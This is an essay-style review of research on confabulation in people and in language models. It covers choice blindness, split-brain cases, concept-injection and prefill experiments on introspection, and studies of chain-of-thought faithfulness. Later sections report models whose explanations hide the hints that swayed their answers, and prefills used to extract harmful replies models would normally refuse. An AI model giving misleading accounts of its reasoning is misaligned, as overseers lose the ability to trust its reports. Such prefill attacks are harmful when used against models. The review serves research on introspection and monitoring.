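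One could conclude that people make up their reasons for real choices too. In a commentary on Johansson and colleagues, Moore and Haggard write that the similarity between the two kinds of explanation implies both may come from the same process. This would support Nisbett and Wilson, who thought that people explain their choices with general theories about why anyone chooses things.

But similar wording is weak evidence of a similar source. Johansson and colleagues cite research on lying in which software that analysed people's words correctly distinguished lies from truths only 60 to 65% of the time, and untrained listeners did no better than chance. Liars know they are making things up, yet their wording barely differs from truthful people's. So a person who remembers why she liked a face and a person who invents a reason could easily use the same words.

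The researchers consider the opposite possibility, that people gave their original reasons in both cases. They reject it because the explanations often fit the new photograph too well. That is a good argument about explanations that mention a feature found only in the new face, but it doesn't apply to explanations that would suit either face.

### Whether people notice and say nothing

People may also notice the swap and not mention it. According to a report on The Psychologist's website, Johansson said that interviews afterwards had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested it more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which then displayed the wrong picture on eight of 30 trials. The picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before people explained their choice. After the experiment, the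 researchers revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. They later identified about five in six of the swaps they had let pass, and they rarely picked pairs that the computer had not swapped. Only 10 people objected to the first swap when it happened, but 31 later identified it. Of the 10 people who never objected to any swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen.

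Those eight knew which picture they had chosen and went along with what the experimenter seemed to want. Confabulation is sincere, so they were not confabulating. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that a person might do this even without an experimenter to please, because a plausible explanation, unlike "I don't know", makes her look like someone who acts for good reasons.

A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women's faces, gave choice blindness more support. People objected to 60% of the swaps but later picked out only 20 of the 68 they had let pass, so about a quarter of all the swaps went unreported. They also made more false accusations than the people who had seen colour photographs. In both experiments, people's pupils widened more after a swap than after a correct picture, even when they said nothing. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign of surprise,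 and therefore of noticing. But in the second experiment, pupils also widened after swaps that people never identified. Those people may have noticed and forgotten, or their brains may have registered a mismatch they were unaware of.

People who picked out a swapped pair afterwards may not have noticed the swap at the time, because they had since learned about the trick. But they could hardly have picked out so many pairs without remembering both what they had chosen and what they were looking at when they explained the choice. The results with colour photographs therefore show that people can retain a record of a choice even when they defend the opposite one. The researchers caution that people may have different reasons for staying silent when a live experimenter hands them a card, since accusing a person of switching cards takes more nerve than blaming a computer.

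### False feedback about a decision

Choosing a face leaves no measurable trace that an experimenter can compare with the person's explanation. In *People confabulate with high confidence*, Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) studied a decision that leaves a trace in brain activity. Thirty people watched a superimposed face and rotating spiral and silently decided which to attend to. The two images faded in and out in turn, so a computer could tell from electrodes on the scalp which one a person was attending to. After five seconds, the computer displayed the image it had detected or, on a quarter of trials, the other one. The person then reported which image they had decided to attend to and how confident they were.

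Reports agreed with the brain recordings 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% after false feedback. Sixteen people also did trials with no feedback, and their accuracy on those fell in between. Accuracy also rose with the strength of the brain signal, whichever feedback people saw. So the reports were related both to something present before the feedback and to the feedback itself, as the combined view predicts. But the researchers controlled only the feedback, so the relationship between signal strength and the reports is a correlation.

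The computer made mistakes too. In training, when the researchers told people which image to attend to, it was right 78% of the time. When it was wrong, its "false" feedback was actually true, and someone who reported correctly counted as confabulating. We can estimate how much this matters. Let t be the chance that a person reports correctly when the feedback matches what she attended to, and f the chance when it does not. If the computer was right equally often in the main task, and its mistakes were unrelated to people's answers, then

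0.78t + 0.22(1 − f) = 0.71

0.78f + 0.22(1 − t) = 0.57

The solution is t = 0.82 and f = 0.68. On these assumptions, people contradicted their own decision on 32% of trials with false feedback, not 43%. They also did so on 18% of trials with true feedback, so the false feedback accounts for 14 of the 32 percentage points.

People were right more often when they felt confident than when they did not if the feedback was true (80% against 58%), but less often if it was false (46% against 66%). Confident errors were most common when the brain signal was weak and variable. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people with little internal evidence adopt the feedback as their own decision and feel sure of it.

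The computer's mistakes offer another explanation. Suppose a person attended to the face, but the computer wrongly detected the spiral and displayed the face as false feedback. She would report the face, correctly and with confidence, and the researchers would record a confident confabulation. This would happen most often when the signal was weak, if that is when the computer tends to be wrong. In a practice phase, the researchers found that the signal was no weaker when the computer was wrong. That is reassuring but a little surprising, since such a system usually makes its mistakes on close calls. The practice phase also had only 20 trials per person.

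### Claiming a decision nobody had time to make

The people in these experiments had all made some choice. In *Retrospective construction of the judgement of free choice* (2009), Simone Kühn and Marcel Brass asked whether people also invent the decision itself. In their experiment, people about to press a button sometimes saw a signal to decide whether to go ahead. Those who pressed the button then said whether they had decided to press it or had failed to stop.

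Cancelling a press that is already under way takes roughly a fifth of a second, and deciding whether to cancel it should take longer. A press that comes very soon after the signal therefore leaves no time for a decision. When the signal simply means "stop", the presses people fail to cancel tend to be fast, which shows what a failure to stop looks like. Some of the presses that people said they had decided to make looked like these failures.

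This is evidence about presses as a group. Reaction times vary so much that a fast decision can take as long as a slow failure to stop, so nobody can tell from a single press that the person was wrong about it. The question also offered only two answers. Someone with no clear memory of deciding or of trying to stop had to pick one, and "I decided" is less embarrassing. Adding "I don't know" as an answer would show how many people really believed they had decided.

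Adam Bear and Paul Bloom (2016) tested whether people sometimes claim to have made a choice earlier than they did. They showed people five white circles and asked them to choose one silently before one of the circles turned red. People then said whether they had chosen the red circle, had chosen another, or had run out of time. The computer picked the red circle at random, so people who had chosen beforehand should have said they had chosen it about 20% of the time. When the circle turned red very quickly, they said so more than 30% of the time. With longer delays, the figure fell to nearly 20%.

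Bear and Bloom concluded that the red circle had influenced choices that people felt they had made before seeing it. Why Evolution Is True's *Bear and Bloom* (2016) quotes Bear describing "an illusion in which the experienced future alters the experienced past". The longer delays help to rule out boasting, because someone who liked to claim successful guesses could do so at any delay. In a second experiment, the effect appeared even in choices that people were highly confident about.

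People may also have used the "ran out of time" answer selectively. Suppose someone has nearly settled on a circle when a different one turns red. The flash interrupts her, and she says she ran out of time. If her own circle turns red, she feels that she had already chosen it. Out of 100 trials, her circle would turn red on 20. If she said she ran out of time on 33 of the other 80 and on none of the 20, she would report choosing the red circle on 20 of the remaining 67 trials, or 30%. The red circle would then have influenced which trials she counted as choices, not which circle she chose. This explanation requires her to say she ran out of time on at least a third of the trials at that delay, so anyone with the data can check whether it is possible.

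Even on Bear and Bloom's reading, people may not have invented an intention. If the flash drew someone's eye to a circle and she then chose it, she was right about which circle she chose and wrong only about whether she chose it before the flash. Her mistake is more like misjudging the time of a decision because of a late beep than like defending the choice of a photograph she did not choose.

### Hearing oneself say another word

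Speech is a good test of whether people know what they meant, because speakers produce several words a second and rarely plan them all in advance. In *Speakers' Acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange*, Andreas Lind and colleagues (2014) had Swedish speakers name the colour a word appeared in and ignore the colour it spelled. The speakers wore headphones that blocked out much of their own voice. The researchers had recorded each person saying the Swedish words for "grey" (*grå*) and "green" (*grön*), and they sometimes played one of these recordings just as the person said the other, so that a speaker who said "grey" heard "green" in her own voice.

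When the inserted word was well timed, people failed to notice about two thirds of the exchanges. Across all missed exchanges, they took the inserted word to be their own 85% of the time. If that percentage also holds for the well-timed exchanges, people adopted a word they had not spoken in about 57% of them. Lind and colleagues argued that speakers often do not know in detail what they are about to say, and partly learn what they meant by listening to themselves. Researchers have since studied a similar question in language models by planting words in their replies.

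Sophie Meekings and colleagues replied in *Do We Know What We're Saying?* (2015) that attention and the available sensory information could account for the results. The naming task is demanding, and the headphones weakened one of the signals that speakers normally use to check their speech. The two Swedish words also begin with the same sounds and require similar mouth movements, so speakers could feel little difference between the word they said and the one they heard. A swap between "grey" and "yellow" would be much easier to feel.

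The task also fixed what people intended. A speaker who sees grey letters means to say "grey" because the instructions require it. If she hears herself say "green", she can believe she said it and still know that she meant "grey", like Anscombe's man who told himself to press Button A and pressed Button B. To find out whether the sound changes what people think they meant, an experimenter would have to let them choose their own words and then ask what they had been trying to say.

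### Split-brain patients

The most famous examples of invented reasons come from people whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. Anything such a patient sees to the left of where he is looking reaches only the right half, which usually cannot speak. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one young patient, P.S., a snow scene on the left and a chicken claw on the right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His left hand chose a shovel and his right hand chose a chicken. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

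In another demonstration, the experimenters flashed the instruction "walk" to the right half of a patient's brain. He got up to leave, and when they asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke. This bears more directly on intentions, because he made up the action's purpose as well as his reason for choosing it. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of everyone's brain contains an "interpreter" that constantly explains what the person does and feels.

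The evidence comes from a handful of patients whose brains had been affected by epilepsy for years before the operation. Writers usually retell single remarks and don't report how often patients said they had no idea. Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) also questioned how divided such patients are. They tested two patients and found that both could report, aloud or with either hand, whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view. But neither could compare pictures on opposite sides. Gazzaniga and his colleagues answered that one half of the brain may pick up cues from what the other half makes the body do. The dispute matters because the standard interpretation assumes that the speaking half had no information about the snow or the instruction.

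Even if that assumption is right, the patients are an odd model for everyone else, because the operation had cut the speaker off from the cause of the action, so he could only guess. People with intact brains may have that information and use it. Johansson and colleagues add that confabulation stands out in patients because what they say clearly conflicts with their situation, while ordinary explanations provide no such contrast. Moore and Haggard's commentary describes patients with utilisation behaviour, who pick up and use objects in front of them without consciously intending to. These patients recognise the actions as their own and still explain them afterwards. But the brain damage that caused the actions may also have removed whatever the patients would normally have reported.

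### When people are most likely to invent

People seem most likely to accept a choice they didn't make as their own when their real choice was weak, quick or soon forgotten. If so, they would be inventing explanations when they don't know enough about their choices, and this would tell us little about the choices they do know about. The experiments mostly fit this pattern.

The most extensive evidence concerns weak choices. Rebouillat and colleagues found that false feedback prevailed when the brain signal was weak. Grassi and colleagues found that people objected more often to a swap when they had been confident in their choice. They also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps. In another study, people who had answered questions about their own rule-breaking, such as cheating in an exam, noticed almost every change to their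 answers. However, a chance to win money made no difference to whether adults choosing between colour photographs noticed swaps, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reaches the conclusion in its title.

Confidence may also affect whether people report a change more than whether they notice it. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, confidence predicted who objected at the time. It was only weakly related to which colour photographs people identified afterwards, and unrelated to which faces they identified. Someone who only slightly preferred one picture may notice that it has changed but not care enough to say so.

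In the 2005 experiment, people with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps, but people with five seconds did no better than people with two. The difference between colour photographs and unfamiliar faces suggests that forgetting matters a good deal. But *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that forgetting alone does not produce the effect. The answer about the woman who smiled supports this, since the person who gave it remembered something about the original face and accepted the other one anyway.

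These conditions usually occur together, because people make trivial choices quickly and then forget them. An experiment could separate the conditions by having people rate pictures weeks in advance, then choose between pairs they had liked equally or very differently. The experimenter would vary how long people had to choose and how long they waited to see the result, and would pay them for every swap they reported so that they had no reason to keep quiet. If people still defended pictures they had strongly disliked, moments after a careful choice, they would not be inventing reasons only to fill gaps.

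### From preferences to intentions

A preference can change while a person is explaining it. Someone who picks up the wrong photograph may look at it again and find that she likes it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people come to prefer the option they wrongly believe they chose. If she then says she likes the woman's earrings, that may be true, although the earrings played no part in her choice. But nothing she learns afterwards can change what she intended to do at a particular moment, such as point to the left-hand card rather than the other one.

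The card trick also left that intention intact. The person meant to point to a card, pointed to it, and received a card from the same place. The trick changed only the face on it. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) studied the reverse case, in which people got the face they wanted but seemed to have chosen it with the wrong action. People rejected the face with very high confidence, and their later preferences changed accordingly. They seem to have kept better track of what they were trying to do than of whom they preferred. But the movement and the intention behind it would normally match, so they may have remembered only the movement.

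The reasons people give in the face experiments also differ from the reasons behind most intentional actions. When the woman at the light switch says she wanted to find a letter, she names a goal that she keeps pursuing after the lamp comes on. If she had invented it, she would have no particular reason to start searching the table. People who choose a face have no further plans for the photograph, so nothing they do next depends on whether they gave the right reason. Experimenters could instead interrupt people partway through an errand, swap the object they had gone to fetch, and see whether they gave reasons for fetching the new object or went back for the old one.

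People sometimes lose track of their goals, as when someone walks into the kitchen and can't remember what she came for. She usually stands there or goes back to where she started in the hope of remembering, rather than making up a reason. She might make one up if someone put a pair of scissors in her hand and asked why she had wanted them.

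## Whether language models consult earlier internal states when asked if they meant an output

Lind and colleagues made Swedish speakers hear themselves say a word they had not said, but they could not change what the speakers had been preparing to say. Researchers who study language models can insert a word (a "prefill") into a model's reply, and can also alter the model's internal activity from before that word without changing the text.

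A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, a series of layers computes lists of numbers called activations. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and the program running the model picks one and adds it to the text. Each layer also stores keys and values for every token. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys and draws most on the values whose keys match best. A model answering a question about its last reply can therefore use what it computed before that reply, including any preparation for what it was about to say.

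The model could also answer without the record of its earlier internal states. It could infer from the visible text what it would normally have said, and deny that it meant the word if the word doesn't fit. Similarly, someone who finds a rude email in her sent folder may conclude that she would never write such a thing, or she may remember what she had intended to write.

Consulting earlier internal states and judging whether a word fits the conversation usually give the same answer, because a word that doesn't fit is usually one the model had not prepared. To tell which method a model uses, an experimenter has to change the preparation while keeping the text the same.

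### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Claude models made by Anthropic, where Lindsey works. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and immediately say what word it thought of. Lindsey then filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually answered that it was an accident.

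Lindsey then used concept injection, which means adding the activation pattern for a known concept to the model's own activations. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations h just before the model answered "Tell me about bread", and subtracted their average for 100 other words:

v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

While the model read the sentence, Lindsey added a multiple of this pattern to the activations at one layer:

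h′ = h + s·v

With the injection, the conversation contained the same words as before, but Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the experiment, more often said it had meant the planted word and explained why the word had come to mind. In one example, it confidently gave a plausible explanation. In the example with "bread", it began to justify the word, then backed away from its bizarre explanation.

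Lindsey used 50 random sentence-word pairs and tried many layers and five strengths. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read up to 20 tokens of each reply and judged whether it said the word was intended. Such a claim counted even if the tested model then backed away from it.

Injecting the matching concept increased the model's claims of intent more than injecting an unrelated concept did, so disturbing the model was not enough to explain the increase. Injecting the matching concept during the question, after the planted word, had no similar effect. Lindsey also tested whether the injection had overwritten what the model read, and found that at moderate strengths the model could still copy out the sentence.

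The injection worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1. In other experiments, where the model had to name an injected concept, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through, but injecting at that layer had no effect in this experiment.

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effects, and many other models showed smaller ones. The smaller effects are less certain because Lindsey reports the largest reduction in denials that each model showed at any layer and strength. If a model disowned 90% of planted words regardless of the injection, the lowest of forty such rates, each based on 50 trials, would be about 80% by chance alone. Lindsey measured each reduction from the lower of two control rates, which partly offsets this problem.

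### A thought planted in advance

The model's claims of intention depended on whether the planted concept matched the word and came before it, which are Wegner's conditions of consistency and priority. Similarly, in the "I Spy" experiment, hearing a matching word shortly before a forced stop made the stop seem more intended. The question also mentioned only meaning to say the word and saying it by accident, so it gave the model no hint that someone else had written it.

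The result with the model is easier to interpret than the one with the students, who shared control of the board and could remember the word they had heard. The model had no part in choosing the planted word, and the injected concept never appeared in the conversation. Someone reading only the transcript would have no reason to change their answer when Lindsey switched the injection on. The model's answer did change, so it depended on an internal state from before the planted word and was to that extent a read-out.

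To do the same with a person, an experimenter would have to stimulate the person's brain to produce an urge to press a switch, then push their hand onto the switch and ask whether they had meant to press it.

The model's claim was also false, because it did not write "bread". If the injection would have led the model to say "bread" anyway, it had something like an intention to say the word and was wrong only in thinking that this intention had produced it. If it would have said "time" even with the injection, it was also wrong about having the intention. An experimenter could test this by repeating the injection at the same layer and strength and letting the model choose its own word.

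The model's explanation is wrong either way. "Bread" appeared because Lindsey had put it in both the activations and the text, not because of anything in the sentence. People who defended a photograph they had rejected were misled by something they saw after choosing, whereas the concept that misled the model was injected beforehand. A report can therefore be read from internal states and still be as mistaken as one inferred from misleading evidence.

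### Whether the word only looked likely

A sceptic could reply that the model never consulted a plan. The injection may have made a sentence about a clock seem related to bread, so that "bread" seemed a natural answer when the model later evaluated it. The model would then be using its earlier activity as evidence about the sentence, not as a record of what it was going to say.

The controls rule out the simplest version of this objection. If the word seemed natural whenever the concept of bread was active, injecting the concept during the question should have had the same effect. The copying test is less helpful, because a model can copy a sentence it has misinterpreted, just as a person who takes a harmless remark as an insult can still repeat it word for word.

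Lindsey also appeals to likelihood, suspecting that some part of the model checks how likely the reply was, given its earlier activations. It is hard to see what else a model could check, because the program picks each token outside the model, and the model's later activity depends only on the text and any injection. If someone typed in the same word the program would have picked, nothing inside the model would be different. The model therefore has no separate record of having chosen a word, whereas a person who presses a switch has signals from preparing and making the movement.

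It matters when the model computed the planted word's likelihood. Before a reply, the model's predictions determine which words the program is likely to pick, so Lindsey calls them "intentions". A gambler can predict that she will gamble without intending to, but a model's prediction of its next word normally determines what it says. If the model checks the planted word against that earlier prediction, it is reading out something that would have guided its reply, but if it makes a new prediction from an altered impression of the sentence, it is inferring what it meant.

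The layer result seems to favour the sceptic, but it doesn't rule out a check on what the model was preparing to say. With the same instructions, an injection two thirds of the way through the model's layers was best at getting the model to name the concept as the word it was thinking of. Yet it did not get the model to say it had meant that word when Lindsey planted it, as we might expect if the model were checking what it was ready to say. However, a change at one layer can affect the processing of later tokens only at higher layers, so if the model makes the check around the middle, a change two thirds of the way through comes too late to influence it. The check may therefore use an early stage of the model's preparation, or just its impression of the sentence.

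### Replacing the record after the reply

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested the open model Llama-3.1-70B in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They paired open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They told the model that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to answer the request and then say whether researchers had written that beginning.

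The model probably had a plan to consult. Across 50 replies to each open request, it kept returning to a few topics. The topics varied much more in a version that hadn't been trained to act as an assistant. Starting the reply with a different topic also made the assistant's predictions of the words that followed less certain.

The researchers then replaced the stored keys and values for the user's request with those from the paired request. They could do this after the model had finished its answer, so the answer and the activity that had produced it stayed the same. In all eight subject areas, they could make the model classify an answer it had written freely as prefilled. In the five areas where the model reliably detected real prefills, the reverse swap lowered the probability of the verdict "prefilled" from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and 0.16 in the fifth.

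The swap also helps answer one version of the sceptic's objection, that the model just notices how surprising the planted words are as it reads them. Asvin G. and Lindsey had found activation patterns that track surprise, so they split the swap's effect into a part along those patterns and a remainder. The surprise part alone left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder alone reproduced the whole effect. The model seems to make a separate comparison when it is about to give its verdict.

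But the swap changes more than the plan, because the keys and values for "Describe haggis" contain the request as well as any preparation to answer it. After the swap, the model may have treated the conversation as one in which the user had asked about haggis. An answer about haggis would then fit the conversation better than one about pizza, even if the model had stored no plan. A better test would swap the keys and values between two wordings of the open request that led the model to prefer different foods. This would change the planned topic while leaving the request equally open.

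### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness when it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: this influence does not pass through the model's own earlier output.
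4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers internally that it is in the state, instead of just turning the state into words.

Grounding is roughly what makes a report a read-out. A report fails the internality criterion if the model infers that it is thinking about bread from reading its own repeated mentions of bread. The prefill experiment is good evidence of grounding and internality, because only the activations differed between conditions. A model's claim that it meant the planted word is inaccurate, at least if the claim implies that the model produced the word.

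Lindsey did not test the fourth criterion directly. A model with an impulse to say "bread" could complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "bread" without having registered the impulse. Asking the model whether it meant a word is a slightly better test, because the impulse to say "bread" would not by itself produce a yes or no.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a looser definition of introspection than Lindsey's. They count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and the internal state helped to cause it, even if it did so through the model's own text. In their example, Google's Gemini correctly inferred from its consistent, unadventurous recent answers that its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was low. Lindsey's third criterion excludes this report because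 it is an after-the-fact inference. Both definitions exclude another of their examples, in which Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and said it had read the poem aloud several times while revising it.

None of the criteria mentions experience, and Lindsey does not try to settle whether models have any.

### How well models notice an injected concept

Lindsey stresses that failures of introspection "remain the norm". In the main test, he told models that a thought might have been injected and asked whether they detected one. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In one failure, it denied detecting anything, used the word "amphitheaters" by mistake, and only then said that it had noticed the thought. It had apparently identified the concept from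 its own output.

Later studies repeated this test on other models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't reliably say what it was, and tend to make up a common, concrete concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports no false alarms across varied prompts, and traces the ability to the training that comes after a model's initial training on text. Removing the activation directions involved in refusing requests improved detection by about 50%, which suggests that Lindsey's figures may understate what models can do.

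Models claimed to have meant a planted word more often after a matching concept than after an unrelated one, which would be hard to explain if they detected only that something was unusual. The prefill check must be sensitive to content in some way, even if the model could not have named the concept.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce these reports. They gave three open models a prompt with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not base its answer on text it had already written. On average, the models chose the right word in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, compared with 10% for random guessing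 among the words.

Attention heads retrieve information from earlier tokens. In each model, a group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which word it named. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their state without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still carried the location of the injected word. When the two groups carried information from injections at different words, the model usually named the word indicated by the router heads.

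These accuracy figures favour the models because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. False alarms were also common in some versions of the task. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

Zou and colleagues designed their task to meet a criticism by Hahami and colleagues, who found that an injection can push a model towards answering yes to any question. Lindsey had tested for this with 20 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. If the injection in the prefill experiment had only encouraged agreement, an unrelated concept should have increased the claims just as much. Singh and colleagues object instead that models may have only a general ability to detect anomalies. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal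 change can still count as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria.

Their study doesn't show how a model decides whether it meant a word. The gate and router heads respond to a disturbance, but answering the prefill question requires comparing a word with what came before it. Lindsey found that the two tasks depend on different layers, which suggests that they use different mechanisms.

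### Prefills without an injection

When nobody tampers with a model's activations, features of the text seem to matter a great deal. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between options such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model's preference was stable. They then planted reasoning or answers that favoured the other option. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether all the text was its own, it detected the planted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where they had placed it. It never disowned text it had written. With more helpful instructions, it detected planted reasoning in 95% of cases.

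After researchers planted an invented earlier answer, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without disowning the planted text on 28% of trials. When they instead wrote the opening of its reply (a prefill), it more often disowned the text but went along with it. Further tests suggested that an unfamiliar style mainly affects whether a model disowns a prefill, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affects whether it goes along with it.

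A model that consults its earlier plan could still be sensitive to style, because it has to compare the reply with the plan, and the plan may include a style. Sensitivity to other cues is harder to explain this way. In transcripts of programming tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Opus 4.5 also cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to another model's messages, and removing the tags substantially changed how often models claimed the text. A model that relies on such tags is inferring from the text, as an onlooker would.

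In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) used prefills to get ten open models to give harmful replies they would normally refuse, then asked the models Lindsey's question. On average, the models still said they had meant 25% of these replies. The best of them, Qwen3-14B, said it had meant 13% of its prefilled replies and 87% of the replies it had written without a prefill. When the researchers asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the reply, it almost always said no, with or without a prefill.

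The models that disowned harmful replies mostly cited safety or their rules about refusing requests. When Nguyen and colleagues edited the models to stop them using the activation direction linked to refusal, the models claimed prefilled replies almost as often as their own, although a similar edit had made models better at detecting injected concepts. The models that disowned harmful replies therefore seem to have recognised them mainly as things they would not say, like the woman who decides that she could never have written the rude email.

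These results don't rule out that the models also consulted what they had prepared, because neither team changed that preparation while keeping the text and the rest of the model the same. Wang and colleagues' questions could be used to test this. An experimenter could take a model that normally prefers indie games, inject the concept of blockbuster games before a planted answer favouring blockbusters, and see whether the model became more willing to call the answer its own.

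## Whether language models' explanations match the process that produced their answers

The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment favoured the stockings on the far right but said they had chosen them for their quality. Language models make a similar mistake. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In some prompts, the correct answer to every example was (A), and the models then tended to choose (A) for the new question. In other prompts, the user suggested an answer. When these cues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering, but they justified the answer on its merits and did not mention the cue.

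Experimenters can establish such mistakes more firmly in models than in people. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individual shoppers' explanations with an effect measured across a group. The same shopper could not make a first choice again with the stockings rearranged. With a model, researchers can ask the same question with and without the cue and see whether that particular answer changes. The comparison is less conclusive if the model's answers vary anyway, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a model can respond differently to the same prompt on different runs.

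### Hints that models use but don't mention

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer models that had learned to reason at length before answering. They put hints in the questions and examined the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small open models. Their hints were a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, a line of metadata giving the answer, and black squares marking the correct option. For every model and hint, a program classified at least 80% of the explanations as not mentioning the hint. The program was unreliable, since only 36% of the mentions it detected were real and it missed about two thirds of the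 real ones.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that an explanation can omit a hint and still be accurate in what it does say. If so, a model that explains the same answer many times should sometimes mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's remark, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two were below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was the metadata or the black squares.

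The 90% figure shows that a model can mention a hint, but not that its usual explanation is a good guide to what influenced it. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16, but a user normally reads only one explanation.

Explanations can also mislead when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", with reasoning for each answer. The paper also reports cases where the reasoning includes no false cause but omits so much that a reader could not predict what the model does.

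### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers usually don't know what process an explanation should match, but Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It found paths working in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, and another works out its last digit. The last digit must be 5, because 6 and 9 make 15, so if the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95.

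When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add the units, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Anyone who saw only the sum and the answer could have given the same explanation by assuming that the model added the way people usually do. The shoppers seem to have explained their choice of stockings in much the same way.

More charitably, the model's explanation could be read as a justification of its answer, since "How did you figure that out?" can be a request to show that the answer is right. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 might explain it to a child as seven groups of eight, without claiming to have just counted them. An experimenter could test whether the model's explanation depends on its computation by disabling one of the paths and seeing whether the explanation changes.

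Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from training. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but it has to develop its own way of doing sums internally because the text doesn't show it how. Training could make it good at both without requiring the explanation to match the computation. Lindsey makes the same point about self-reports in general, describing the examples of introspection in training data as a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent.

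An explanation copied from people can still be true. Anthropic found that Claude plans rhymes in advance. After a line ending in "grab it", Claude represented the word "rabbit" before it began the next line. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the line ended in "habit", and when they injected the concept "green", it ended in "green". If Claude reported planning the rhyme first, the report would be true, but it might only repeat what poets say. To test this, an experimenter could inject "green" and ask Claude, before it wrote the line, which word it was planning to end on. Repeating what poets say would not lead it to answer "green".

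Anthropic acknowledges that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model.

### Whether explanations help predict what a model will do

Hint tests are becoming less useful because newer models are less easily swayed by hints. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning was faithful to the process behind the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of such tests.

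Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a test that needs no hint. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Suppose a model says that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would say about a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the share of correct guesses, the score is

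gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they correct 10 of every 30 errors, so the gain is 33%.

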